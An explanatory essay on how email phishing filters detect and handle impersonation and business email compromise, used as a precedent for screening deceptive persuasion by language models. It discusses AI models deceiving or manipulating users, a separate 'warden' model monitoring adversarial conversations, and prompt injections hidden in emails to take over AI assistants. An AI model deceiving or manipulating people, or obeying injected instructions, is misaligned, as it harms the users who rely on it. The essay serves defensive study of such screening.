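# Email phishing filters as a precedent for screening AI-written persuasion

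## Email filtering, language models and the terms of the comparison

Email filtering is the automatic inspection of incoming mail, usually on behalf of the person or organisation that receives it. Its most serious target is phishing, in which messages trick recipients into giving up credentials, money or access. Mail providers have worked on the problem for a couple of decades. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce enormous quantities of persuasive text, some of it deceptive. Several writers have suggested screening that text roughly as mail systems screen email. Whether email is a good guide depends on how its filters work, how much harm their mistakes do, and how closely a model's deceptive text resembles a phishing email.

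### The path of an email

*High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a real attack with the names changed. The attacker impersonates Jane Smith, a colleague of Joe Barnes at acme.com, and asks Joe whether he is around, because "Jane" needs to send a wire transfer to a vendor as soon as possible. The sender's address ends in acrne.com, with "rn" in place of "m".

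Suppose Acme has an email gateway, which inspects each incoming message before it reaches the mailbox. When an attacker's server connects, the gateway can act before it receives the text. Microsoft lists the reputation of the sending network address and of the sending domain among its checks at this "edge", and a gateway can refuse a connection that fails them. Authentication comes next. Three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let the owner of a domain declare which servers may send its mail, sign that mail cryptographically, and tell receivers what to do with mail that fails authentication. They can catch a forged acme.com address, but not mail from the lookalike domain acrne.com, which the attacker controls and can authenticate.

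The gateway then examines the text, links and attachments. It may deliver the message, attach a warning, send it to the spam folder or put it in quarantine, where it stays until someone releases or deletes it. It can also delay the message to allow further checks. Google (2017) announced that Gmail would delay suspicious messages by up to four minutes for this purpose. In Microsoft's product, most mail goes through four phases of filtering before it arrives.

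A filter can still act after a message is delivered. Microsoft's "zero-hour auto purge" removes messages already in the mailbox. BEC-Guard, the detector that Cidon and colleagues built, works only after delivery. The mail provider notifies it of each new message, and it moves attacks from the inbox to a quarantine folder. CIAOPS's *End to End email protection with Microsoft 365* (2020) describes another check, in which Microsoft rewrites the links in incoming mail so that a click goes first to a service that tests the destination.

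Jane's message has no link. If Joe reads it and starts the transfer, no mail filter stands between him and the bank.

### Spam, phishing and its targeted forms

Spam is unsolicited bulk mail, such as an advertisement for cheap watches sent to a million addresses. It is a nuisance, but the offer may be genuine. A phishing email may also go to a million addresses, but it tries to deceive the recipients, for example by using a bank's name and asking them to log in on a copy of the bank's website.

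Spear phishing is phishing written for a particular person or organisation. *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a sender who writes to employees of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory as "LBNL IT Staff" from an outside help-desk address. The paper divides such an attack into a lure, which wins the recipient's trust, and a payload, which exploits it. The lure is nearly always a borrowed identity. The attacker can forge a trusted person's address, copy only the displayed name, invent a plausible new sender, or break into a real account and write from it. Authentication blocks only the forged address. The payload may be malware, a page that collects passwords, or an action outside the mail system, such as a payment.

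Jane's request is business email compromise, in which a targeted message impersonates a colleague or supplier, usually to obtain a payment. These messages often contain no link or attachment. The FBI put losses between 2013 and 2018 at $12 billion. In a random sample of 3,000 such attacks, Cidon and colleagues found that 46.9% sought a wire transfer and 40.1% wanted the recipient to click a link. Another 12.2% began by only trying to start a conversation, typically by asking whether the recipient was free for something urgent, and requested money after the recipient replied.

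Older filters look for malicious content or for the same message going to hundreds of people. An impersonator's email that reads "are you available?" has neither, so these filters have little to detect. The only false thing in it is the sender's name, which a company can check because it knows which addresses the real person uses.

### How a language model comes to persuade

A language model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of human writing, and developers then use human feedback to make it a helpful conversation partner. Its text reaches people in several ways. A person may use it as a writing tool, sometimes one that does most of the work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a system that collects public information about a target, writes a personalised phishing email and sends it. A model may also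 talk to the reader directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that hundreds of millions of people come across AI-generated content every day, in chat assistants, customer service, companion apps and elsewhere. A model may also act as an agent, carrying out a task with some independence and writing to others along the way. The recipients may be agents too, and *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) evaluates how one agent persuades, deceives or coerces another. A model may produce persuasive text because someone instructed it to, or as a by-product of training, for instance when developers reward answers that users like.

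### What counts as persuasive deception

Most persuasion is harmless. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) follow earlier work in separating rational persuasion, which relies on reasons and sound arguments, from manipulation, which misrepresents facts or exploits cognitive biases. Deception is manipulation that tries to create a false belief. Persuasive deception is an attempt to change what someone believes or does by creating a false belief, including through true but misleading statements.

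Both halves of that definition are open to dispute. "Attempt" suggests an intention, which philosophers have traditionally required for deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) keeps that requirement but ties belief to behaviour, so a system deceives if it intentionally leads someone to accept a falsehood while not itself operating as though that falsehood were true. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) requires no mental state, only that the system's signals induce false beliefs and lead to outcomes that serve its objectives. The second approach is more practical for a screen, which has access to text but no reliable access to a model's intentions, so "attempt" is best read in that functional sense.

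The inclusion of true statements matters more. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, gives the case of a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes under a plan, knowing that everyone will. *AVCORP* (2026) names several such techniques, including cherry-picking, misframing (accurate information in a skewed context) and strategic omission. *Inter-Agent Influence* uses a narrower rule. It counts invented approvals, claims that the source documents contradict and false claims about what an agent can do, but excludes framing, omission and the selective quotation of true facts. The narrower rule is attractive because a judge can check each statement against the documents, but it would not count the politician's statement.

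Under Tarsney's own test, a statement, true or false, is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs away from those they would endorse after seeing all the relevant public information and having enough time to think. This definition fits the tax example well. Applying it directly would mean putting real people through that process, which Tarsney concedes is not remotely realistic at scale.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

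A classifier is a program that scores how likely a message is to belong to a class, such as phishing. The system acts on messages that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate mail. The counts below are invented and assume a filter that handles a million emails.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phishing | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
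| Legitimate | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate messages flagged, here 999 of 999,000, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 900 of 1,899, or about 47%. More than half of the flagged messages are therefore legitimate, even though the filter flags only one legitimate message in a thousand.

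The reason is the base rate, the share of all messages that are harmful. Write r for recall, b for the base rate and f for the false-positive rate. Out of N messages, bN are harmful and the filter flags r·bN of them. The other (1 − b)N are legitimate, and it flags f·(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

When attacks are very rare, most alerts are false unless the false-positive rate is also very low. Ho and colleagues built a detector at the Berkeley laboratory for a collection of 370 million emails containing fewer than ten known spear-phishing attacks. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would have meant 370,000 false alarms. With ten attacks and perfect recall, precision would be about 0.003%, or one real attack in about 37,000 alerts. For even half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate could be no higher than about one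 in 37 million. Some attacks had surely gone unnoticed, but even if there had been a hundred attacks, there would have been about 3,700 false alarms for each.

Cidon and colleagues found business email compromise in fewer than one in 50,000 emails. At that rate, if a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails, fewer than 2% of the emails it flagged would be real attacks. For their detector, BEC-Guard, the figure was 98.2%, with one false positive in 5.3 million emails.

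The base rate of deception in text from language models depends partly on how deception is defined. If selective truths count, the rate is high, because a good deal of ordinary marketing copy is deceptive. The rate may be very low if only statements that contradict a document count, and false alarms could then outnumber correct detections even with an accurate filter, as they can for email.

### Earlier comparisons, and four conditions

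Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this comparison in 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he predicts that people will deal with the digital world through an AI assistant, and that an AI system trying to convince them of something will have to get past it. He says the assistant is "going to be like a spam filter", and its user will never see what it rejects. He assumes the assistant will be at least as smart as the system trying to persuade its user.

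In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that phishing emails are "just regular emails". The malice is usually in the linked page or the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that defences belong downstream, and they name email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses as the best defences against phishing. Their argument is strong when the harm is outside the text, but it applies less to conversations in which the text itself is misleading.

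Others proposed screening without using the email analogy. Beth Barnes suggested in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that people could use machine-learning systems to filter manipulative content out of what they read. Tarsney's "defensive systems" would leave the text in place and add an assessment and missing context, perhaps through a browser plugin.

Screening AI-written persuasion would have to share four features with email filtering for the precedent to apply: a harm that can be checked, a point at which to intervene, tolerable errors, and a screen independent of the sender.

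Joe can check easily by telephoning Jane, but checking is much harder for a reader alone with a persuasive assistant. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a model that argued for an assigned answer. Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation came to trust an always-wrong model 21% of the time, compared with 67% for an always-right one. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded participants 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Many of the questions that people bring to an assistant lack the kind of correct answer that the experimenters could reveal here.

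An email is complete when it reaches the gateway and can be held there, but a conversation arrives one message at a time. Wachowiak and colleagues tested a "warden", a second model that reads the chat and can privately warn the user after each message from the first model, before the user replies. A screen can therefore intervene during a conversation, but each time it has only the exchange so far.

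Errors in email filtering are tolerable partly because someone can release a wrongly quarantined message. A needless warning during a conversation may change the user's mind before anyone can correct it. When the assistant was honest, the warden lowered the rate of appropriate decisions by an average of 8.6 percentage points. In a hiring exercise, it too often flagged fair discussions of two candidates' trade-offs as steering. Half the conversations in that study were adversarial by design, a far higher share than in any of the email data. Adversarial conversations would be rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.

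Email filtering easily meets the condition of independence, because Acme or its supplier runs the gateway and the attacker cannot set its threshold. By contrast, the company that offers an AI assistant may also run the screen, and may build both from the same model. Wachowiak and colleagues separated the roles by giving their warden its own instructions and no access to the other model's private reasoning. The warden cut the adversary's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. However, both models came from Google's Gemini family, so the separation was only partial.

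## How an email filter scores a message

A filter can use evidence in the text and evidence about the sender. Evidence in the text is what the recipient could read for himself, such as a request for money or a claim that it is urgent. Evidence about the sender includes who controls the server that sent the email, whether this person has used this address before, and the route the email took. If the real Jane Smith sent Joe Barnes the attacker's request for a wire transfer, word for word, the email would be legitimate, and only evidence about the sender would distinguish it from the attacker's. Links and attachments fall between the two kinds, because a filter judges a link mainly by the history of the site it leads to.

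### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

An email has two sender addresses. The sending server gives one when it connects, and recipients rarely see it. The other appears in the "From" line that the recipient's mail program displays. The basic design of email doesn't require the two to match or verify that either is genuine.

SPF checks the address that the sending server gives when it connects. The owner of acme.com uses the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names, to list the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving system checks whether the connecting server is on that list. With DKIM, the sending system adds a cryptographic signature to the message in the name of a domain, and the receiving system verifies it with a key that the domain's owner has published.

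An attacker can pass both checks and still forge the From line. Anyone who owns a domain can publish an SPF list for it and sign mail in its name, then put jsmith@acme.com in the From line that Joe sees. DMARC closes this gap by also requiring alignment, which Herr and Levine define in *RFC 9989* as a match between the domain in the From line and a domain that has passed SPF or DKIM. "Strict" alignment requires the two domains to be identical. "Relaxed" alignment, which nearly all domain owners find sufficient, requires only that both belong to the same organisation's domain. Under relaxed alignment, news.example.com aligns with foo.example.com but not with foo.example.net.

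The domain's owner also publishes a preference for mail that fails: do nothing, quarantine it or reject it. The receiver does not have to comply. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* dates the current version of the standard to 20 May 2026. That version forbids receivers to reject a message solely because the owner asked for it, since too much legitimate mail fails. For example, a bank may write to a customer at jones@alumni.example.edu, an address that only forwards mail. The university's server then delivers the email to the customer's real mailbox, but that server is not on the bank's SPF list. Mailing lists cause similar trouble, so list software now commonly rewrites the From line.

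Forging the exact address is the only way of borrowing an identity that fails these checks. Lookalike domains and invented senders pass because the attacker controls the address, and mail from a stolen account passes because Acme's servers sent it. A borrowed display name passes if the address behind it is genuine. Cidon and colleagues reproduce an email with the display name "Jane Smith" and the address greyowl1234@comcast.net. Many mail programs show only the name.

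Herr and Levine write that DMARC does not cover lookalike domains, display names or content analysis. They also warn that a pass shows only that the owner authorised use of the domain, not that the message is safe to deliver.

In another example from Cidon and colleagues, the From line has Jane's exact address, but a separate "reply-to" line sends Joe's answer to an Outlook account. DMARC would stop this message only if Acme enforced the standard. In 2019 the vast majority of organisations did not enforce it, partly because a set-up mistake can block an organisation's own marketing mail. Even so, forged addresses made up only about 1% of the attacks in the study, because ordinary spam filters had already removed most forged messages. Microsoft reports that attackers still exploit complicated mail routes and badly configured protections to send forged messages that appear to come from inside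 the organisation.

### Sender history, links, attachments and wording

Once a filter has identified the domain that sent an email, it can look at the sender's history. Flagging every familiar name that arrives with an unfamiliar address would catch the "Jane Smith" at comcast.net, but it would also flag a lot of ordinary mail. At the Berkeley laboratory, this rule would have flagged about 1.35 million emails over nearly four years. Ho and colleagues found that 52% of the names with at least 100 emails there had used more than one address. People write from personal accounts, several people share the name John Smith, and one organisation may use separate addresses for help and donations.

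Flagging unfamiliar sender names works no better. More than 60% of all sender names at the laboratory appeared in three or fewer emails. A rule against new names would have raised 1.1 million alerts, even if it had used hindsight to exempt every sender who later became a regular correspondent. The security staff examined a sample of these emails and found conference invitations, mailing-list notices, advertisements for trial software and help-desk messages.

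Link reputation records other people's experience with a site, including whether it is on a list of known malicious sites, how many people visit it and how long it has existed. Over half of the web addresses that employees at the laboratory clicked in emails were ones no one there had visited before, so rating each exact address would have been useless. Rating the whole registered domain would have been too generous, because a phishing page at attacker.blogspot.com would share Blogspot's good reputation. Ho and colleagues therefore rated the full host name, in this example "attacker.blogspot.com".

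A filter can compare an attachment with known malware or open it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and observe its behaviour. Microsoft also checks whether the same file has already proved malicious in another customer's mail. These defences work well enough to change what attackers do. None of the successful spear-phishing attacks at the Berkeley laboratory involved a malicious attachment. The laboratory scanned its mail aggressively and kept its machines up to date, so an attacker using an attachment would often have needed an expensive, previously unknown software flaw, while a false login page requires only a website.

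Wording is the most direct evidence of a message's purpose, but it is weak on its own because finance departments send genuine urgent payment requests. Some earlier research systems compared an email's writing style with the supposed sender's usual style. According to Ho and colleagues, the best of these systems had false-positive rates between 1% and 10%. The laboratory handled more than 250,000 emails a day, so even a 1% rate would have meant more than 2,500 false alarms daily.

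Reputation and volume both depend on repetition, which a tailored attack avoids. In the email from comcast.net, "Jane" asks about an unpaid invoice and links to firetruck4u.net. The sender's address is with a large, respectable provider. Only one person has received the text and the link, so the link is on no list of malicious sites. The site may even belong to a small business with a good record whose server the attacker has broken into. Microsoft's "fingerprint matching" flags mail that closely resembles an earlier malicious message, but there is none in this case. The email is still unusual because it combines a familiar name, a strange address and a site that has nothing to do with Acme. To detect that combination, a filter needs information about what is normal at Acme.

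### The Berkeley Lab detector

Ho and colleagues built a detector around this kind of local knowledge. The laboratory withheld the text of emails and web pages for privacy reasons, so the researchers worked from mail headers, a log of web visits, and records of logins from network addresses that an employee had not used before.

The detector examines an email only when someone clicks a link in it. Stealing a password through a fake login page requires a click, so this restriction misses little. It reduces the number of emails to examine from 370 million to about two million, which makes the proportion that are phishing about 180 times higher. The alert comes only after the click, but the same calculation could run when the email arrives and redirect risky clicks to a warning page.

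The filter assigns four numbers to each click on an emailed link. Two describe the linked host: the time between the first visit by any employee and the email's arrival, and the number of visits employees had made. The other two describe the sender and differ between three sub-detectors, one for each kind of impersonation that DMARC does not prevent.

| Impersonation | Sender feature | More suspicious if |
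|---|---|---|
| Name spoofer: a trusted name with another address | Weeks in which the name sent mail every weekday | High |
| | Days on which this name and address appeared together | Low |
| Previously unseen attacker: an invented name and address | Days on which the name sent mail | Low |
| | Days on which the address sent mail | Low |
| Lateral attacker: a colleague's real account | Employees who had logged in from the same city | Low |
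| | The account owner's earlier logins from that city | Low |

For the weekday feature, a high value is suspicious because an attacker gains nothing by using someone else's name if nobody trusts it. The features for invented identities are based on the assumption that an attacker will use the identity sparingly, since each use gives an employee another chance to recognise the fraud.

Ho and colleagues ranked the clicks against one another because the laboratory knew of too few attacks to train a classifier, and choosing a cut-off for each number by hand would have been arbitrary. Their method, Directed Anomaly Scoring (DAS), gives each click one point for every other click that is no more suspicious on any of the four numbers. The security team decides how many alerts it can handle, and DAS returns that many of the highest-scoring clicks.

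The following five clicks are invented and are shown with values for the name-spoofer sub-detector. Click A is on a link in an email from a "Jane Smith" with a new address. Click B is on a link to a popular news site, sent by a colleague from a personal account. Click C is on a link in a small shop's newsletter. Click D is on a link to a new conference site, which a colleague recommends from her normal address. Click E is on a link in a supplier's routine email.

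| Click | Days since first visit to host | Visits to host | Weeks of daily mail from name | Days name and address appeared together | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 170 | 40,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 22 | 110 | 1 |
| E | 150 | 5,000 | 8 | 120 | 0 |

A scores 4 because it is at least as suspicious as each of the others in every column, counting its tie with B in the column for name and address. D scores 1 because it is more suspicious than E in every column, but less suspicious than B and C in the name and address column, since the colleague has used her address for months. C, the newsletter, links to a nearly unknown site and comes from a nearly unknown sender, but it scores 0 because nobody would bother to imitate its name. With a budget of one alert, the team would see only A.

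A standard anomaly detector might well pick B, since 40,000 is the most extreme number in the table. Such methods measure how rare an event is, regardless of whether its values are unusually high or low, but a very large number of visits is a reason to trust a site. They also tend to flag events that are extreme on one feature and normal on the rest.

Each night, the detector ranks the past month's clicks and stores the most suspicious ones, keeping thirty days' worth of alerts for each sub-detector. The next day, a new click raises an alert if it is at least as suspicious as one of the stored clicks. If the detector instead waited to rank a whole month of clicks at once, some alerts would be delayed by weeks.

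Ho and colleagues tested the detector on 1,232 days of mail with a budget of ten alerts a day. It found 17 of 19 spear-phishing campaigns, including two successful password thefts that the laboratory had not known about. It raised a median of seven alerts a day across 100 randomly chosen days. The best standard method, kernel density estimation, found four campaigns with the same budget and would have needed 91 alerts a day to find 17. Gaussian mixture models would have needed 147, and a nearest-neighbour method 2,455.

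The comparison probably favours DAS. Seven of the 19 campaigns came from the laboratory's own incident records, and the other twelve came from alerts that earlier versions of the same detector had produced and staff had checked by hand. An attack that only a rival method would have flagged had little chance of being included. Still, the gap between 10 and 91 alerts is large, and the way the standard methods treat direction is a clear reason for it.

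Both missed campaigns used invented identities. In one, the attacker put the false login page on Dropbox, which at the time let users host web pages under its own name. The host therefore had an excellent reputation, and encryption hid the visit from the laboratory's monitor. The detector worked as well with three months of logs as with six, but with one month it missed another attack and the median rose to 18 alerts a day, because too many senders and sites looked new.

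At ten alerts a day, the detector would produce about 12,300 alerts over the whole test, or roughly 700 for each campaign it found. Cidon and colleagues put its precision at 0.2%. The laboratory could accept this because one analyst needed less than 15 minutes to review a month of alerts. Analysts could dismiss 98% of them from the subject line, sender and link, in about two seconds each. They were using evidence from the emails' wording that the detector did not have. For example, an email that promised to explain the reader's stomach trouble was plainly not spear phishing.

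### BEC-Guard

The Berkeley detector cannot catch the request for a wire transfer because it contains no link. BEC-Guard covers attacks with and without links, and Cidon and colleagues had far more data to build it from. Most of them worked at Barracuda Networks, a security company with access to a year of email from 1,500 customers. The researchers labelled over 7,000 attacks in that email, enough to train classifiers.

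BEC-Guard works in two stages. The header stage uses only the sender, recipient and reply-address lines to detect emails that bear an employee's name but do not come from that employee. It matches variants of a name, such as "Smith, Jane" with "Jane J. Smith" and "Bill" with "William". It then checks whether the address belongs to the company, how often the name and address have appeared together, and whether replies would go to a different address. It also checks how common the name is, since an outsider called John Smith may share a name with an employee. BEC-Guard keeps a list of services, such as LinkedIn, that legitimately send mail in an employee's name with a different reply address. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, makes the decision.

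The content stage reads only the emails that the header stage has flagged. One classifier examines the text. It first removes greetings, signatures, names and very common words, then gives each remaining word or pair of words a weight. In the usual form of this calculation, the weight of a word w is

(share of the email's words that are w) × log(N / n),

where N is the number of emails in the collection and n is the number that contain w. Suppose "urgent" and "please" each appear once in a five-word email. If 1,000 emails in a million contain "urgent" and 300,000 contain "please", their weights are about 1.4 and 0.24. The classifier compares the resulting list of weights with those of earlier emails and adopts the verdict of the nearest ones. In the attacks, the highest-ranking phrases included "got moment", "urgent response" and "complete task". An earlier version had used a hand-written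 list of suspicious words, which someone had to update every day.

A separate classifier evaluates links using the popularity of the email's least popular domain, the length of its web address and its registration date. A link to a new, obscure site is weak evidence of phishing in general, because such sites are common, but it is much stronger evidence in an email that already appears to impersonate a colleague.

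The division also made the training data practical to collect. Only one email in 50,000 was an attack, so finding 1,000 attacks by reading emails at random would have meant reading about 50 million. The researchers instead used database queries to find every email that might be an impersonation, and read only those. To train the header stage, they also needed a manageable sample of legitimate mail that included every important type, so they sorted the legitimate emails into 85 clusters and drew from each in proportion to its size.

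The test gave these results:

| | Precision | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Header stage alone | 11.7% | 1 in 6,300 | 100% |
| Both stages | 98.2% | 1 in 5.3 million | 96.9% |

The base-rate formula offers a check. The researchers found 4,221 attacks in 200 million emails, so b is about 0.0000211, or one in 47,000. For the header stage, r is 1 and f is 1/6,300, or about 0.000159. The formula gives

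0.0000211 / (0.0000211 + 0.000159) ≈ 11.7%,

which matches the reported precision. For both stages together, the reported recall and false-positive rate give a precision of 99.1%, where the paper has 98.2%. That looks close, but it means that 0.9% of the alerts would be false instead of 1.8%. Working backwards from 98.2%, the false-positive rate would be about one in 2.7 million. The combined figures therefore agree only within a factor of about two. Cidon and colleagues trained on half of the data and tested on the other half, so one possible explanation is that they counted false positives in the tested half and divided by all 200 million emails. Even the less favourable rate is better than their goal of one in a million.

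The same arithmetic explains why the order of the stages matters. Checking the headers first removes nearly all the legitimate mail, so the text classifier in the content stage does not have to be extraordinarily accurate. More than one in nine of the emails that reach it is an attack. The figures in the table suggest that it wrongly flags between one in 400 and one in 800 of the legitimate emails it reads. If it read all the company's mail and made errors at the same rate, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be real attacks.

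Recall is harder to interpret because it is measured only against the attacks that the labelling found. The labelling queries searched for employees' names on mail with an outside sender or reply address. The header stage checks for the same thing, so its recall of 100% is not surprising. Cidon and colleagues looked for other misses in reports from five customers, chosen because each had reported at least one missed attack. In a month, BEC-Guard caught 60 attacks at these companies and missed five that the customers knew of, which would give a recall of 92%. Two of the five impersonated people outside the company, one used the job title "Accountant" in place of a name, and the text classifier failed to recognise the other two. The 92% figure is biased downward because the customers were chosen for having reported misses, though any attacks that nobody noticed would bias it upward.

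The errors in the main test also show the limits of each kind of evidence. BEC-Guard missed an email that asked for gift cards, because no attack in its training data had asked for them. It also wrongly flagged emails from former employees who wrote from personal accounts to ask for their tax forms. These emails were genuine, even though they combined an employee's name, an outside address and a request for sensitive information.

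### Profiles of how a sender's mail is built

BEC-Guard has very little evidence of forgery when a forger copies Jane's exact address and leaves the reply address unchanged. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2018), Gascon, Ullrich and colleagues tried to detect such forgeries from the email's structure, using 46 types of feature that don't depend on what the text means. Some reflect the sender's habits, such as copying in other people or attaching certain kinds of file. Others come from the mail program, which may put the header lines in an unusual order or break an encoded attachment into lines of 60 characters. The rest record the servers and time zones the email passed through.

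The system turns each email into a list of ones and zeros showing which features are present. An average email has 69 of these features. One version of the classifier counts the features on which a new email differs from each earlier email in the mailbox, then picks the most common sender among the closest matches. If that sender is not the person in the From line, the system flags the email as a forgery. Another version, a support vector machine, fits a boundary between each sender's emails and everyone else's.

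Gascon and colleagues tested both on 760,603 emails from 17,381 senders. To simulate a forgery, they took a real email and relabelled it with the name of the sender under attack. They varied how much the attacker knew, and measured how many forgeries the system caught when it wrongly flagged one legitimate email in 10,000:

| What the attacker has | Nearest neighbours | Support vector machine |
|---|---:|---:|
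| No email from the sender or the sender's domain | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Email from someone else at the same domain | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Email from the sender | 48.1% | 30.1% |

Delivery-route features carried the most weight. An attacker can add false route information before sending an email but cannot remove what later servers add. Such a profile helps little once the attacker controls the sender's real account, because the email then comes through the usual infrastructure.

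Half of the emails in this test were forgeries. If only one in 50,000 were forged, about 15% of the emails flagged by the nearest-neighbour version would be forgeries, even in the best case. Profiles are therefore more useful as one signal among several than as a reason to block mail. They also matter less where domain owners enforce DMARC, which detects a forged address directly. Fewer than one in twenty of the emails that Gascon and colleagues collected carried a DKIM signature.

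### What filters use in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's current filter still relies on much of this evidence. It checks mail against SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Microsoft says the second phase of its filtering, "sender intelligence", includes a check for accounts that have started to behave abnormally. Its list of detection technologies includes file reputation, rules written by analysts, and separate checks for the impersonation of brands, domains and individual people. The filter uses "mailbox intelligence" to recognise the impersonation of individuals. Fleming College's *Email*, a help page for the college's staff and students, describes this as a model of each mailbox's usual correspondents. The model applies the idea behind Ho's and Cidon's sender histories to a single user.

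The main addition is a language model that analyzes the content of emails. Microsoft introduced language models against business email compromise in 2024, and now lists "LLM content analysis" by "purpose-built large language models" among its detection technologies. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish* (Cohen, 2025) announced an extension to phishing in general, which had been running since April 2025 and blocked a million phishing emails a day.

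Cohen also reports an accuracy above 99.99%, but this figure is hard to use. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, so if one email in 50,000 were an attack, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.998% accurate. The announcement includes no recall or false-positive figures to compare with BEC-Guard's. Cohen describes the model as analysing "all messages classified as phish". If other checks make that first classification, the language model, like BEC-Guard's content stage, is applied where the base rate of attacks is already high.

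A language model should interpret emails better than a table of word weights does. It could probably recognise a request for gift cards as a request for money, even if no earlier attack had used one. It ought to help most with what Microsoft now categorises as "task fraud", short and apparently harmless emails that ask for help with some task. But if an email contains only the words "are you available?", understanding them perfectly does not reveal who wrote them.

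Many current attacks are less careful than the impersonation of Jane. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million attempts at business email compromise in the first quarter of 2026, most of them low-effort, generic opening messages. Such messages resemble one another, so filters based on volume and similarity can still catch many of them.

The text alone can be nearly conclusive when an email contains a prompt injection, meaning instructions that try to take control of an AI assistant that reads the recipient's mail. Microsoft began to introduce a check for these in July 2026, and its filter treats such messages as phishing with high confidence. A genuine colleague may ask for an urgent payment, but has little reason to slip commands for someone else's assistant into an email.

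### How much of the evidence lies outside the words

The Berkeley detector and the sender profiles of Gascon and colleagues did not use an email's wording. BEC-Guard used both headers and content, so its results give a rough estimate of what each contributed. Before any check, the odds that an email in the test was an attack were about 1 to 47,000. The header stage raised them to about 1 to 7.5, a factor of 6,300. The content stage then raised them to about 55 to 1, a further factor of roughly 400, though some of that came from the reputation of links rather than the wording. This estimate somewhat overstates the headers' contribution, since the researchers had used headers to find the attacks, but the header stage still contributed more than the content stage.

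An email filter can start by checking the sender's identity, but that wouldn't help screen an assistant's answers to its own user. The user chose the assistant and knows where the answers come from, so even a deceptive answer would pass every such check. A screen would have to start with the text and any facts it could look up, and work at the base rate that BEC-Guard's text classifier did not have to work at.

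## How a suspicious message is held, marked or withdrawn

A score has no effect until the filter acts on it. The filter can refuse the email, put a warning above it, or do something in between. Suppose a new supplier sends Joe Barnes a genuine invoice and Acme's filter mistakes it for phishing. The harm depends on what the filter does next and on who finds out about the mistake.

### Refusal, quarantine and the junk folder

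Refusal is the strongest response. Acme's server returns an error code while the supplier's server is still connected, usually within seconds. Joe sees nothing, and Acme has no copy that anyone could release. But the supplier's server normally passes the error on to the supplier, who then knows the invoice did not arrive and can telephone.

Quarantine keeps a copy of the email, but the sender gets no error message. Microsoft lets administrators decide whether recipients receive a notice. Without a notice, neither Joe nor the supplier may realise that anything is wrong.

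Microsoft's filter gives suspicious mail one of several verdicts. What follows depends on the verdict and on which of Microsoft's ready-made policies the organisation uses:

| Verdict | Default policy | "Standard" policy | "Strict" policy | Can the recipient release it from quarantine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk mail or spam | Junk folder | Junk folder | Quarantine | Yes |
| High-confidence spam | Junk folder | Quarantine | Quarantine | Yes |
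| Phishing | Junk folder | Quarantine | Quarantine | Yes |
| High-confidence phishing | Quarantine | Quarantine | Quarantine | No |
| Malware | Quarantine | Quarantine | Quarantine | No |

Microsoft's *Manage quarantined messages and files as a user* lists the default permissions for quarantined spam and phishing. Administrators can change some of these, but they cannot let recipients release malware or high-confidence phishing. Recipients can at most request the release of such an email, and Microsoft sends the request to the organisation's administrators, who approve or deny it.

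According to Microsoft's *Quarantined email messages in EOP and Defender for Office 365*, mail caught by the spam and phishing filters stays in quarantine for 15 or 30 days by default, and administrators can choose any period from 1 to 30 days. An emailed invoice due in 30 days could be deleted from quarantine before the supplier sends a reminder.

Employees cannot release emails that contain prompt injections, because these emails count as high-confidence phishing. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that Microsoft caught almost 10,000 such emails in four weeks.

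Under the default policy, an ordinary phishing verdict only sends the invoice to the junk folder. Joe can open it there and move it to his inbox without asking anyone, so this mistake is the easiest of the three to reverse. But he has to think to check the folder, and he could retrieve a real attack just as easily.

### Attachments and links

A filter can also deliver the text of an email while holding back its attachments. Microsoft opens attachments in a virtual environment to check them, which typically takes up to 15 minutes and sometimes longer. An organisation that does not want to delay whole emails can use Dynamic Delivery. According to Microsoft's *Examine how Safe Attachments protect against malicious attachments*, the text arrives first, with a placeholder for each attachment. During the scan, the recipient can preview most PDFs and Office documents, and can click a placeholder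 to check the scan's progress. When the scan finishes, a harmless file replaces its placeholder.

If the scan wrongly flags the invoice as malicious, the file goes to quarantine, where the security team decides what to do with it. Joe still has the supplier's message, so he knows a file is missing and whom to ask. Less seriously, he may forward the email before the scan finishes and send a colleague only the placeholder.

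This option does nothing about the text. "Jane's" request for a wire transfer has no attachment, so it would reach Joe without delay.

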